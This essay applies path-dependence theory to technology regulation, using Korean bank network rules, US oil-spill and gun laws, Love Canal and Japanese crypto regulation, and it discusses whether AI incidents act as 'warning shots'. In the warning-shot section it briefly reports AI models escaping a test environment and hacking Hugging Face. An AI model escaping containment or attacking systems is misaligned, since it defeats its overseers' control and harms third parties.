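# Formative incidents and path dependence in national technology regulation

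## The claim and its terms

Countries regulate the same technologies in different ways, and some of these differences last for decades. One explanation is path dependence, in which a country's early decisions make similar decisions easier later and a change of course harder. Those early decisions often follow an incident, such as a cyberattack, a data breach or a financial collapse, that exposes a gap in the rules. The government fills the gap quickly, and the new rules may remain long after the firms involved have repaired the damage.

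South Korea has such a rule. After a cyberattack paralysed the computer systems of several banks and broadcasters in 2013, the authorities ordered financial firms to keep their internal networks apart from the internet, to make it harder for hackers to reach critical systems. The requirement, known as network separation, has applied since September 2013, according to The Korea Times (2024). By 2024 the regulator in charge of it, the Financial Services Commission, wanted to loosen it. The commission's *FSC Introduces Roadmap to Make Improvements to Network Separation in Financial Industry* (2024) referred to "upgrading outmoded regulations" and described the rule as an obstacle to cloud software and generative AI. The loosening was still under way in 2026. Park's *Fighting AI with AI* (2026) reported that the commission's chairman announced on 5 November 2026 that a task force would draft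 a plan for phasing the rule out by the first quarter of 2027, and that the better-prepared firms could move first.

The general claim behind such cases is a chain of four links:

1. An incident draws attention to a problem.
2. The authorities choose a first response.
3. The response entrenches itself, as firms, agencies and later rules adapt to it.
4. Alternatives that were once available become costly.

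The Korean case shows entrenchment clearly. The 2024 roadmap called for relaxing the rules on financial data security in stages because the whole system rested on closed internal networks. But the claim of path dependence holds only if each step from incident to entrenched rule occurs. Many incidents lead to no new rule. A government can also adopt a rule in a panic and repeal it two years later with little resistance, in which case the incident mattered but the claim is still false.

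### Five terms

*Regulatory style* is a country's habitual way of regulating: who is in charge, which tools they use (licences, bans, technical rules, disclosure, lawsuits) and how strictly they use them. The Korean roadmap, for example, proposed moving from a system that lists what firms must do to one that states principles, leaves firms to assess their own risks and penalises them when their security fails. Because a single law is not a style, an incident shaped a country's style only if the first response to it also set the habits by which the country went on to regulate other things.

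A *focusing event* is a sudden, harmful event that draws the attention of the public and policymakers to a problem at the same time. The 2013 attack was one because it struck banks and broadcasters together, and neither the public nor the government could easily overlook it.

A *critical juncture* is a short period in which several outcomes were possible and the choice people made had lasting effects. The months after the 2013 attack, when Korean officials were deciding how banks should protect their networks, are a candidate. The juncture is the period of choice, and the incident at most opens it. *The Study of Critical Junctures* (Capoccia and Kelemen 2007) defines the term more carefully, as a relatively short period in which the choices of the people involved are much more likely than usual to affect the outcome. The period must be short compared with the process that follows, so a decade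 might count as a juncture for an outcome a century later, but hardly for one the year after. Choices must also be more likely to affect the outcome during the period than either before or after it.

Capoccia and Kelemen add that a juncture is always specific to a particular institution. An attack on banks may open the rules on bank networks to change but leave the law on personal data as it was. They also insist that a juncture can end in no change at all, if people seriously considered a change and rejected it. By contrast, Collier and Collier's *Critical Junctures and Historical Legacies* (2011, written in 1991) described critical junctures as periods of significant change, which typically take different forms in different countries. Capoccia and Kelemen object that anyone who studies only the changes will miss the cases where change nearly happened, and so overrate the influence of whatever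 came before the changes. This objection is serious for regulation, because a list of famous laws, each paired with the disaster that preceded it, will always make disasters look powerful.

*Path dependence* is a process in which early steps make later steps in the same direction more likely and a change of direction harder. For example, if a rule keeps a network closed, a bank that has designed its software for that network for ten years has more to rebuild when the rule is repealed than it had in the first year. This definition is close to that of the political scientist Paul Pierson. His *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (2000) reserves the term for processes with increasing returns, in which each move along a path makes another more likely because the benefits of the present course grow relative to those of its rivals. Pierson took the idea of increasing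 returns from economics, drawing heavily on W. Brian Arthur, and thought it captured well Margaret Levi's narrow definition, in which path dependence has to mean that once a country has started down a track "the costs of reversal are very high".

The sociologist James Mahoney put more weight on how a path begins. In *Path dependence in historical sociology* (2000), he confined the term to sequences in which contingent events set off patterns that are then more or less determined. The essay *Path dependency and contingency* (2012) quotes his three requirements. The process must be highly sensitive to early events. Those events must be contingent, meaning that earlier conditions cannot explain them. Once they have happened, inertia must keep the process moving toward the same outcome.

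Pierson also expects small or chance events to matter, but defines path dependence by the feedback that follows them. The two disagree more sharply about what Mahoney calls reactive sequences, chains in which each event provokes the next. If a strict rule provokes a backlash that leads to its repeal, Mahoney's definition can count the sequence as path dependent. Pierson's does not, because the rule did nothing to keep itself in place, and Pierson thought that using the term so broadly had made it much less clear. The narrower definition is more useful for explaining why countries stay with what they first chose.

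*Lock-in* is the state in which a rule or institution persists even though those who run it would now choose another. The Korean commission comes close to saying this of its own rule, which it declared out of date in 2024 and was still enforcing in late 2026. Lock-in can occur without anyone having made a mistake. Pierson discusses an argument by the economists Liebowitz and Margolis that a result cannot reasonably be called inefficient if people chose as well as they could with the information they had. He grants that this may be the right standard for advising governments, which cannot act on knowledge they do not have. But the early choice still helps explain why a country regulates as it does, however sensible it was at the time.

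### A weak claim and a strong one

Rixen and Viola, in *Uses and Abuses of the Concept of Path Dependence*, complain that the term often refers only to the vague notion that history matters. Pierson finds the same looseness in William Sewell's definition, on which path dependence means that earlier events affect the possible outcomes of later ones. This weak claim has some merit. In an example Pierson borrows from Andrew Abbott, a trade union has organised 40 per cent of its potential members, and it makes a great difference whether the figure used to be 100 per cent or 10 per cent. But the weak claim does not imply that any path is hard to leave. It is true of every country and every law, and it would not help a government decide what to do in the month after an attack.

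The strong claim is that an early, partly accidental choice excluded alternatives that were open at the time. The words "accidental" and "excluded" are easy to misread.

Economists often explain path dependence with examples in which nobody decides the outcome. W. Brian Arthur imagined an island where cars arrive all at once and each driver picks a side of the road. As one side gets ahead, more drivers join it, so a dog running into the road may determine which side the whole island uses. Capoccia and Kelemen reply that in the actual history of traffic, powerful people chose the side and other powerful people carried the rule abroad. Paris introduced an official keep-right rule in 1794, and Napoleon's conquests then spread the French standard to Belgium, the Netherlands, Switzerland, Germany, Poland and other countries. In technology regulation, too, ministers, legislators and agency heads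 make the choices. Their choices are not random, and they are accidental only to the extent that earlier conditions left these people free to choose otherwise and the outcome then depended on who was in office, which proposal was ready, or what kind of incident happened to come first.

An option can be excluded in this sense and still be possible. Levi compared a country's options to the branches of a tree, where a climber can move from one branch to another but tends to follow the one on which she began. Pierson explicitly denies that path dependence makes any arrangement permanent. Change continues within narrower limits until something erodes the feedback that sustained the old arrangement. The strong claim is that an option a government could have adopted easily in the first year becomes so difficult by the tenth that the government does without it or needs another decade to adopt it.

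Stated this way, the claim can be tested. If it is true, two countries with similar institutions and technology that happened to experience different incidents should keep regulating differently even after their circumstances become alike.

### Three tests

Such claims are often hard to pin down. When a researcher asserts that some event was a critical juncture for some outcome, as *The Logic of Critical Event Analysis* observes, it is hard to know exactly what the assertion means, because the literature lacks a theory of causality. Three questions make the strong claim definite enough to fail:

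1. Was another response open at the time?
2. Did the response outlast the conditions that produced it?
3. Did attempts to change it fail, or cost a great deal?

To judge whether another response was possible, Capoccia and Kelemen ask researchers to reconstruct the decision step by step and establish which options were both available and viable to the people who made it. A rejected bill, a rival draft from another ministry or a split among advisers is good evidence of such an option. A foreign example is weaker evidence. Chambers' *FSC Unveils Network Separation Improvement Roadmap* notes that people had increasingly come to see the Korean policies as a restriction unique to Korea. If so, other countries dealt with hackers without that restriction, but this does not show that any of their methods were available to officials in Seoul in 2013.

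Asking whether a rule has outlasted the conditions in which it made sense guards against a simpler explanation, that the rule survives because it still works. Pierson warns against assuming that an institution exists because of the purpose it serves, but some do, and path dependence isn't needed to explain those. Korea's separation rule has outlasted only one of its original conditions. Much of the software that banks want to use now runs on the internet, but the security threat remains. Park reports 40 security incidents at 37 financial companies between 30 September and 3 November 2026. Hwang Suk-jin, a professor at Dongguk University, argues that separation has kept intrusions from spreading to critical systems, and would rather have different degrees of it than none.

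Attempts at change that failed or proved difficult are the most direct evidence of lock-in, and also the easiest to misjudge. If nobody has tried to change a rule, people may be content with it or may think the attempt hopeless, and it is hard to tell which from outside. Easy, successful change counts against the strong claim. Pierson gives the example of Britain's shift to the metric system, where the main difficulty was getting everyone to switch at the same moment, which a government can simply order. A long series of partial reforms supports the claim, but less strongly than an outright defeat, since reformers may move gradually out of caution as well as because change is difficult. The Korean reforms are of this kind, and the regulator itself, the Financial Services Commission, conceded in *Network Separation Rules to be Eased in Financial Sector* (2026) that the slow pace of easing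 might hold the industry back.

A case supports the strong claim only if the answer to all three questions is yes. If a rule has lasted and resists reform, but the government never had a real alternative to it, the case shows that rules are durable, but the incident explains little.

On the rival view, incidents only speed up what a country would have done anyway. *Lessons from small and highly-digitalised Estonia* (Carmichael, 2025) leaves room for this view. It found that Estonian decisions after cybersecurity crises drew on prior knowledge and experience, and that crises often hastened decision-making.

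### Why AI raises the question

Many countries are writing their first AI rules during a run of incidents, so path-dependent sequences may be starting now. Korean finance is again an example. In May 2026 the commission, worried about attacks by advanced models such as Anthropic's Mythos, made 49 large firms eligible for one-year exemptions from network separation so that they could use AI to defend themselves. Breaches followed in the autumn. On 1 December the commission announced that it would write rules for AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves) that make financial transactions for customers. *금융권 AI 전환 속도 낸다⋯망분리·데이터 규제 손질* (도, 2026) explains that the commission is doing this because existing financial law was written for human conduct and leaves unclear what an agent may do and who is responsible when something goes wrong.

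If the strong claim is right, the order of events matters a great deal. Pierson points out that in a path-dependent process, an event that would have had a large effect early on may have none if it comes too late. Governments that could align their AI rules fairly easily in 2026 might then find it difficult in 2036. If only the weak claim is right, they lose little by adopting different rules at first and coordinating once they know more.

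Nobody can yet say whether these years are a critical juncture, because Capoccia and Kelemen define a juncture as short relative to the effects it sets off, and those have not happened yet. For AI, the only one of the three questions that can be answered so far is whether governments could have responded differently. Evidence on whether responses persist and how hard they are to reverse has to come from older technologies, where decades have passed since the incident.

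## Why some incidents lead to new rules and most do not

An incident can start a country on a regulatory path only if it leads to a new rule, and most incidents do not. To find out why, the political scientist Thomas Birkland compared the aftermath of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents in *After Disaster* (1997). Some disasters changed what Congress worked on, but many did not. A good deal depended on who had already organised around the hazard. A community of scientists and engineers pressed for earthquake research and safer buildings, but hurricanes had no comparable group.

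Birkland's definition of a focusing event, quoted in *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor, Birkland and colleagues, 2021), is stricter than the everyday one. The event must be sudden and relatively rare. It must cause harm or reveal possible harm, and that harm must affect or threaten a definable place or community. Policymakers and the public must also learn of it at virtually the same time, which leaves an agency or a company little chance to play it down. Birkland called such events *potential* focusing events because nobody can know beforehand whether an event that meets these conditions will have any effect.

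The definition excludes some very large events. DeLeo and colleagues checked COVID-19 against it and found that only the harm clearly matched. The pandemic was rare, but it reached the United States over several weeks, it struck everywhere, and American health officials had issued emergency testing protocols two days before The New York Times first reported the outbreak. Congress still enacted eleven laws in response by the third quarter of 2020, one of them worth $2 trillion. These laws paid for relief and testing or loosened the terms of existing programmes, and none tried to prevent another pandemic. Legislators can evidently mount a large response to a crisis without regulating anything, so counting the laws that follow events will overstate how often those events lead to new rules.

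### The Exxon Valdez and the bill that was already there

The term "focusing event" comes from John Kingdon's 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policy*, which explains how governments come to act in terms of three streams of activity. The problem stream consists of problems competing for officials' attention, and statistics, experience with existing programmes or a disaster can push one of them forward. In the policy stream, specialists work out proposals, often long before anyone asks for them. The politics stream consists of party control, the wishes of interest groups and the national mood as elected officials perceive it. When the three streams come together, a policy window opens, and people who already have a proposal can get it onto the government's agenda.

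The standard example of a window is the Exxon Valdez oil spill. The tanker struck Bligh Reef in Alaska on 24 March 1989 and spilled more than 11 million gallons of crude oil. In August 1990 Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act, which gave federal agencies new powers to prevent spills and make polluters pay. The ideas behind the law were much older than the spill. *30 Years Ago*, a timeline from the American ocean agency NOAA, opens with a House bill dated 16 March 1989, eight days before the accident. *Coastal Oil Pollution* (Kurtz, 2004) describes provisions that had stalled for decades in a few congressional subcommittees friendly to the industry.

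Political scientists use the term "policy monopoly" for stable conditions that control both how people define an issue and who gets to decide it. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) traces the concept to Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones. While a monopoly holds, policy in an area can stay the same for a very long time and many incidents will have no effect, but policy can change abruptly when the monopoly breaks down.

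Even then, the change was neither automatic nor quick. According to *1990*, an account by the pipeline company Alyeska, both houses had passed versions of the act by November 1989 but needed another nine months to reconcile them. More spills in the meantime kept the subject alive. Mulkern's *How Long to Pass an Oil Spill Bill?* (2010) counts 18 months from the disaster to the law, although Democrats, Republicans, the industry and environmental groups all agreed that the country needed one.

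The 2010 blowout in the Gulf of Mexico shows how much of this was luck. It was the same kind of hazard in the same country, and it too interrupted a long shift in public and political opinion towards producing more oil and worrying less about safety. But Carrigan found in *Reform in Real Time* that the interruption did not last, and that attention had returned to energy costs even before engineers capped the well.

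Matejova's *Silver Linings* treats the Exxon Valdez spill, along with the earlier Torrey Canyon and Santa Barbara spills, as a critical juncture. That is defensible for the timing of the American law, whose provisions might otherwise have stayed in subcommittees for another decade, but less so for its content, much of which had been proposed before the spill.

### Counting bills and laws

Capoccia and Kelemen complained that researchers choose famous cases like this one because something happened afterwards. A better test is to count what followed every event of a given kind. Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2019), in *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy*, did this for the United States, where state governments are the main regulators of firearms. They matched the 20,409 gun bills introduced in all fifty state legislatures between 1990 and 2014, 3,199 of which became law, to a list of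 shootings in which at least four people died.

Their difference-in-differences design compares the change in the number of gun bills in a state that has just had a mass shooting with the change in other states over the same period. It assumes that where and when a shooting happens is close to random. Their model multiplies each state's usual number of bills by one factor for the year, one for the state's own trend and one for a shooting in the year before, and adjusts for such things as whether the legislature was in session. The factor for a shooting was about 1.15, so one mass shooting led to about 15 per cent more gun bills the following year, or 2.4 extra bills in an average state. Each additional death raised the number by a further 2.3 per cent, and shootings with more media coverage led to more bills.

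The results for enacted laws were different. Where Republicans controlled the legislature, the number of laws that *loosened* gun restrictions roughly doubled in the year after a shooting. Luca and colleagues found no significant effect on laws that tightened restrictions or on laws enacted by Democratic legislatures.

The study has two limitations, though neither explains why the loosening laws doubled. Luca and colleagues had two people judge from a summary whether each law tightened or loosened the rules. The two agreed only 52 per cent of the time, so the finding about direction rests on 37 per cent of the laws. The control for year also absorbs any reaction that happened across the whole country at once, so the study could miss the effect of the most notorious shootings.

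DeLeo and colleagues ran a similar exercise on diseases. They counted how often six outbreaks came up in the Congressional Record and The New York Times in each of 103 quarters from 1995 to 2020, and related the counts to the number of human cases worldwide. A rise of about eight bird flu cases, a typical swing for that disease, was associated with roughly a third more entries in the Congressional Record. For COVID-19, a typical swing was about 1.7 million cases. DeLeo and colleagues associated a rise of that size with almost 70 per cent more entries, though the coefficient in their logarithmic model implies a doubling. With either figure, congressional attention bears little relation to the number of people who fall ill.

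### What raises the odds

Incidents with visible victims are much more likely to lead to new rules. Mass shootings accounted for about 0.13 per cent of American gun deaths between 1989 and 2014, yet Luca and colleagues estimate that each death in a mass shooting led to far more bills than a death in an ordinary homicide. The age of the victims matters as well as their number. At a 2026 panel, Gill Whitehead of Oxford University spoke of society's "very low tolerance for harm to children" and said she expected incidents involving them to bring more regulation (Bracy 2026, *AI risks are here*). A data breach such as the one at Equifax in 2017 is less likely to lead to new rules because its victims have no visible injuries.

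People must also be able to identify who was responsible. Those responsible can escape much of the blame by presenting an event as unforeseeable bad luck, a claim that DeLeo and colleagues describe as consistently influential. When the Exxon Valdez hit Bligh Reef, everyone knew whose ship it was. By contrast, Andrew Strait of the UK's AI Security Institute told the same panel that it took whistleblowers and companies' internal studies to provide enough evidence for action on social media. Birkland once thought that an event tied to one time and place was less ambiguous than a diffuse problem because people could more easily agree on its cause, but challenged that assumption in a later conference paper (Birkland 2019). The gun laws support the later view, since a shooting has an obvious time, place and culprit, yet legislators still draw opposite lessons from it.

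The most important factor is probably whether an organised group has a proposal ready, though organised groups can also prevent change. According to DeLeo and colleagues, school shootings attract enormous attention but seldom change policy, because the issue is bitterly contested and each side promotes its own account of the problem, crowding out the other. They also cite research that single events tend not to create opportunities for policy change. Experience has to accumulate, sometimes in neighbouring jurisdictions, until officials recognise a pattern.

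Finally, an incident has to happen when little else is competing for attention. Slides on the gun research by Poliquin, Luca and Malhotra cite a finding by the economists Eisensee and Strömberg that disaster relief depends on news coverage as well as on need, and that coverage depends on what else is in the news. In an extreme case, in the spring of 2020, Congress voted only on COVID-19 legislation for three months and put off all other business until late in the year, so an incident in any other field would have had almost no chance of leading to new rules.

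### How fear spreads

Vivid events also change how serious people think a risk is. People judge how likely something is by how easily an example comes to mind, a shortcut psychologists call the availability heuristic. Kuran and Sunstein's *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999) adds a social mechanism. People who know little about a danger take their beliefs from those around them, and doubters keep quiet for fear of disapproval. Each expression of alarm makes the danger easier to call to mind, which prompts more alarm. Kuran and Sunstein call this process an *availability cascade* and the people who try to start one *availability entrepreneurs*.

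Their main example is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York, built on more than 21,000 tons of buried chemical waste. Early in 1978 the Environmental Protection Agency found low levels of carcinogens in nearby basements and judged that they were not a threat. That June a resident named Lois Gibbs read alarming stories in the local paper and began taking a petition door to door. The governor was in a close race for re-election, and by August the state had declared a health emergency and agreed to move 239 families. Later studies that seemed to show high rates of miscarriage and chromosome damage made national news before other scientists discredited them, and anyone who questioned the studies risked being accused of helping a cover-up. In 1980, when 80 per cent of Americans wanted prompt federal action on abandoned waste sites, Congress passed the Superfund law, with $1.6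 billion to spend over five years.

Kuran and Sunstein regard the episode as a costly error, citing follow-up studies that found no abnormal health trends among the residents. Their history relies on the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, a noted sceptic of environmental alarms, so it gives one side of the argument. They concede that such campaigns often do good by forcing long-neglected problems into the open. As in the Exxon Valdez case, work on a law had already begun. By their account, the EPA was drafting an ambitious law on contamination before the publicity of 1978.

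Alarm of this kind has little to do with how likely the harm is. In *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks*, Sunstein and Zeckhauser (2011) asked people what they would pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. When the description was vivid, people offered the same amount even if the risk was ten times higher. Such alarm can also last. Kuran and Sunstein report that Americans kept ranking waste sites among the country's worst environmental problems through the late 1980s, and that Congress had allocated $13.6 billion to cleaning them up by 1994.

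### The dispute over AI warning shots

In debates about advanced AI, a *warning shot* is a limited incident taken as evidence of a larger danger to come. Many people who worry about advanced AI expect one to create the political will that arguments have not. They think the danger is too abstract for most politicians, and that an AI system that does real damage would make it concrete.

Holly Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, calls it a fantasy to expect an AI disaster to serve as a clear warning. She imagines an AI that runs the machines in intensive care units and decides that several thousand patients would be better off dead. The news comes out one hospital at a time. One hospital blames a power cut and another a faulty update, and by the time investigators find the real cause, many people have settled on an explanation or lost interest. Some start debating end-of-life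 care. Elmore argues that an event works as a warning only on people whose existing view of the world gives it meaning. ChatGPT was a warning to her because she knew the linguistic arguments that a computer could not talk like that. Other sceptics add that people have to infer that an event was a warning shot. By definition the worst did not happen, so anyone can take the event as proof that the danger was overblown, as some people do with the near misses of the Cold War.

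An objection from game theory is that even a warning everyone understands might change little. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models AI development as a race in which the winner takes nearly everything and a catastrophe would harm the leader and the follower equally. Because the harm is the same in either position, fearing it more gives a developer no reason to slow down. A developer who believes its own system is safer than its rival's may even speed up. In the model, only a change in the payoffs helps, such as a law that makes developers liable for the damage they cause. This result depends heavily on the assumption that coming second is worth almost nothing. But it suggests that an incident's effect depends on what governments do afterward, which is what the studies of spills and shootings measure.

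Those studies support the hopeful side on one point, that incidents quickly and measurably produce attention and bills. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Within two days, a House bill to let the government shut down risky models appeared (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*).

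The evidence favours Elmore on what happens next. Legislators read the same shootings in opposite ways, according to what they already believed, and something similar happened after the Hugging Face attack. *Even After an AI Cyberattack* (Bolt, 2026) reports that the chief executive of the hacked company thought existing cyber laws were probably sufficient. Her intensive care example is plausible because harm from social media took so long to reach legislators for the same reason: nobody could say for certain what had caused it.

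But Elmore probably overstates how prepared the public has to be. Almost nobody at Love Canal had a theory of toxic waste in 1977, yet three years later most of the country wanted a law. The EPA already had a draft, just as the House already had a bill before the Exxon Valdez ran aground. A prepared public may matter less than a prepared proposal and someone in office who wants to pass it. If AI incidents work the same way, each will tend to speed up whichever bill a legislature's majority already favours, which could as easily be one that loosens the rules.

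## How the first response takes its form: financial failures

Once a government decides to act on an incident, it has to choose a rule, usually in a hurry, and three things shape its choice. The first is the existing powers of the authority that takes charge, so a central bank tends to act through banks and a securities regulator through disclosure. The second is which remedies have already been drafted, since officials favour these, as Kingdon's account of proposals waiting for a policy window suggests. The third is how people describe the failure. When an exchange loses its customers' money, they may blame thieves, bad management or the product itself. The police can deal with theft and a licensing system can deal with bad management, but people who object to the product will want a ban.

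### Mt. Gox in Tokyo

Mt. Gox, a Tokyo company, ran the world's largest bitcoin exchange. Its website went offline at the end of February 2014, and within days the company sought court protection from its creditors, having lost some 850,000 bitcoins, most of which belonged to customers. According to Kozuka's *Modernization of Payment Systems Law in Japan*, the exchange reportedly had 127,000 claimants, of whom only 0.8 per cent, or about 1,000 people, were Japanese.

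The government did not regulate bitcoin at first. In March 2014, answering written questions from a member of the upper house, it said that it foresaw no legislation on bitcoin and that no agency was in charge of bitcoin exchanges. In June a group of lawmakers from the ruling Liberal Democratic Party also recommended against legislation. According to CoinDesk's *Japan Decides Against Bitcoin Regulation, for Now* (2014), Takuya Hirai, one of the lawmakers, said the party would for the time being "avoid a move towards legal regulation". The group wanted an industry association with voluntary guidelines, and the industry set one up. The lawmakers also wanted to replace the term "virtual currency" with "valuable record", a name for something that was neither money nor property. In April 2015 a study group on payments, part of the council that advises Japan's financial regulator, the Financial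 Services Agency (FSA), also saw no need to deal with bitcoin.

Bitcoin's legal classification mattered because it determined which authorities were responsible for it. In August 2015 the finance minister, Taro Aso, said that bitcoins would fall to the finance authorities if they were currencies, but he wondered whether they were really goods (Financial Services Agency, *Press Conference by Taro Aso*, 2015). The same month, the Tokyo District Court dismissed a Mt. Gox customer's claim for the return of bitcoins, ruling that Japanese law allowed ownership only of tangible things. Eighteen months after Mt. Gox collapsed, Japan still had no agency in charge of exchanges and had not settled the legal status of the bitcoins the exchange had lost.

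### Mt. Gox or the money-laundering standards?

Japan changed course because of pressure from abroad. In June 2015 the leaders of the G7 countries, meeting at Elmau in Germany, promised "appropriate regulation of virtual currencies" to prevent their use in financing terrorism. In the same month the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, published guidance advising countries to register or license firms that exchange virtual currencies for ordinary money and to make them check who their customers are. The payments study group became a working group and had a proposal ready by December. The cabinet sent a bill to parliament in March 2016, and parliament passed it unchanged in May. The law took effect in April 2017.

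Most accounts give the law two causes, the FATF's reports and the weaknesses that Mt. Gox had exposed. *Virtual currencies* (Goto, Kuribayashi and Saito) names both, as does *Development of Legal Framework for Virtual Currencies in Japan* (Nakazaki and Kawai, 2016), which was written while the bill was before parliament. The two causes can be separated fairly well. In the sixteen months between the collapse and the Elmau summit, a party group and an official study group both considered regulation and decided against it. After Elmau, officials drafted a law in six months. The law's timing is therefore due almost entirely to the international standards, and Kozuka also thinks that they caused the political decision against regulation to fail.

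Mt. Gox had more influence on the contents of the law. The requirements for identity checks, record-keeping and reports of suspicious transactions came from the FATF. But the law also required exchanges to keep customers' money and coins separate from their own, have an auditor confirm the separation, protect customers' data and explain the risks to them, none of which does much to stop money laundering. Britain, also a G7 country under the same standards, had had no failure like Mt. Gox, and when it began registering crypto firms in January 2020, it did so only to combat money laundering. This is only one comparison, but it suggests that without Mt. Gox, Japan would have had a registration law at about the same time with much less protection for customers.

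Neither cause explains why the rules went into payments law, since the FATF left the choice of statute to each country. The working group that drafted the proposal was already busy modernising payments. The Financial System Council's *Summary of the Report by the Working Group on Payments* (2016) covers virtual currencies last, after such matters as bank transfer formats and cash withdrawals at convenience stores. There was also a suitable law to amend. The *Payment Services Act* (Japanese Law Translation, 2009) requires firms other than banks to register if they issue prepaid cards or transfer money. The drafters added exchanges to the list and applied the act's existing penalties to them. This was a sensible shortcut, and it meant that for the next nine years Japanese law treated bitcoin chiefly as a means of payment.

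### New York and China

New York and China also wrote rules for bitcoin in these years, but both had begun to act before Mt. Gox failed, so their rules did not begin as responses to that failure.

New York's Department of Financial Services, which supervises the state's banks and insurers, opened an inquiry in August 2013. It sent 22 subpoenas, according to Orrick's *New York Considering Virtual Currency Regulations; Issues Subpoenas to Bitcoin-Associated Companies* (2013), and was concerned that exchanges might be transmitting money, which the state already regulated. In November its head, Benjamin Lawsky, announced a hearing on whether virtual currencies needed a special licence, which he was already calling a BitLicense (Orrick 2013). On 11 February 2014, two weeks before Mt. Gox went dark, Lawsky said he was coming to the conclusion that existing money transmission rules were not enough.

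In an order in March, Lawsky cited the collapse of Mt. Gox as evidence of an "urgent need for stronger oversight" and invited exchanges to apply to set up in the state, according to FinTech Futures' *Wheels in Motion for Digital Currency Regulation in N.Y* (2014). The proposed rules followed in July 2014 and the final ones on 3 June 2015, a few days before the Elmau summit. Two rounds of public comment in between changed less than the industry had hoped, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2015). Lawsky justified the licence by saying that a firm that looks after other people's money accepts closer scrutiny so that the money does not "disappear into a black hole", ATM Marketplace reported. New York, like Japan, described the failure as that of a firm that nobody had supervised properly. But New York had an agency that could write the rules itself, while Japan needed an act of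 parliament and at first had nobody to propose one.

China issued the first binding rule of the three. In December 2013 the central bank and four other authorities declared that bitcoin was a virtual commodity without the legal status of money. They left individuals free to trade it at their own risk but barred banks and payment companies from dealing in it. In September 2017, after a boom in start-ups raising money by selling their own tokens, the authorities outlawed such sales and ordered the exchanges to stop trading. In September 2021 they declared all cryptocurrency business illegal, including foreign exchanges' services to people in China. The central bank was protecting the currency and the financial system, and the exchanges' bank accounts were the obvious thing for it to control.

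Mt. Gox therefore can't explain why the three governments responded differently. Each response followed closely from who was in charge and which powers they had. Three cases don't prove much, though, and China would probably have disliked a currency beyond its control whichever ministry had taken the lead.

### Coincheck and the industry's own regulator

Nagase and colleagues call Japan's first cryptocurrency rules minimal in the Japan chapter of Dewey's *Blockchain & Cryptocurrency Regulation* (2026). In January 2018, nine months after the rules took effect, hackers stole tokens worth about $530 million from Coincheck, one of the country's largest exchanges. Coincheck was not yet registered, because the law let existing firms keep trading while the Financial Services Agency (FSA) considered their applications. The FSA then inspected the other exchanges, found weaknesses in most of them,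 mainly in cybersecurity and money-laundering checks, and ordered them to improve or suspend business, according to Chambers' *Fintech 2026* (2026). The agency had been trying to nurture the industry, but it reconsidered that policy after the theft, according to Tsurumaki's *Japan's virtual currency registration system is about to change*.

In October 2018 the FSA gave an industry body, the Japan Virtual Currency Exchange Association, the legal status of a self-regulator. *Who is Driving Financial Market Governance of Cryptocurrencies in Japan?* (Doege, 2021) points out that the ruling party had asked two existing trade associations to form it, although many people took the FSA's decision as a reaction to the thefts. The party group had proposed self-regulation in 2014 as an alternative to law, and the 2016 bill included it by providing for an association of this kind. Self-regulation was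 already familiar in Japanese finance, where securities dealers have long had a similar body. The association can now block any exchange from offering a new coin. One FSA official reportedly explained that experts could make the rules faster than bureaucrats.

Parliament amended the law in May 2019, and the changes took effect a year later. Exchanges now had to tell the FSA before they offered a new coin, rather than afterwards. They had to put customers' money in trust and, under the detailed rules, keep at least 95 per cent of customers' coins in "cold wallets", which have no connection to the internet. They had to match any customer coins they kept online with an equal amount of their own coins held offline. Customers also gained the right to be repaid before other creditors. This fixed the problem exposed in 2015, when the Tokyo court ruled that the Mt. Gox customer could not reclaim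 coins because the law did not allow anyone to own them.

The amendments also moved contracts that bet on the price of a coin, and tokens that pay their holders a share of profits, to the Financial Instruments and Exchange Act, Japan's securities law. Ordinary coins stayed under payments law, even though most customers were buying them as investments by the end of 2017, according to Goto and colleagues. Parliament was adding new rules on top of old ones without removing them, a process known as *layering*.

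These rules were tested in November 2022, when the international exchange FTX ran out of money. The FSA ordered FTX's Japanese subsidiary, FTX Japan, to suspend business and keep its assets from flowing to affiliates abroad. FTX Japan's customers could start withdrawing their money and coins in February 2023, while customers of the parent company had to wait until 2025 for the American bankruptcy to begin paying them. The separation of customers' assets, which Japan adopted because of Mt. Gox, had worked as intended. But payments law gave the FSA no power to order an exchange to keep assets in Japan. The FSA could do so only because FTX Japan happened to be registered under securities law as well. Parliament added the power to payments law in June 2025.

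### From payments law to securities law

By then the FSA was preparing to abandon the payments framework. The Financial System Council's *Report by the Working Group on Crypto-asset Systems* (2025) sets out the case for the change. Japanese exchanges held over ¥5 trillion in more than 13 million accounts, and in one survey 86.6 per cent of holders said they owned crypto mainly for long-term price gains. The FSA was receiving more than 350 inquiries and complaints a month, most of them about fraudulent offers or transactions. Securities law already dealt with such problems through disclosure, rules on advice and penalties for market abuse. The council also warned that cold wallets alone no longer guaranteed safety. In May 2024 thieves had stolen 4,502.9 bitcoins from another registered exchange, DMM Bitcoin.

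Parliament passed the change on 15 July 2026. Jiji Press' *Japan Enacts Bill to Boost Crypto Assets Regulation* (2026) reported that the law restricts insider trading in crypto assets and raises the maximum sentence for trading without registration from three years in prison to ten. The law gives crypto assets their own category instead of treating them as securities, because the council had reasoned that a security entitles its holder to something, such as dividends or interest, and a bitcoin does not.

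The three tests give a mixed result here. Another response was certainly possible in 2014, because the ruling party's group chose it. It is less clear whether Japan could have used securities law from the start. Kozuka's account of the drafting includes no such proposal, and the participants in 2015 were payments specialists.

The response outlasted the conditions that produced it. The description of bitcoin as a means of payment was out of date within a year of the law taking effect, but it is still the basis of regulation because the new law need not come into force until July 2027. In August 2026 a subsidiary of the financial group Nomura registered under the old act, becoming the first new exchange in four years. Chepkova (2026), in *Why Japan Approved a New Crypto Exchange for the First Time*, describes a review built around more than 400 questions and notes that nobody has yet decided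 how firms that have passed it will move to the new system.

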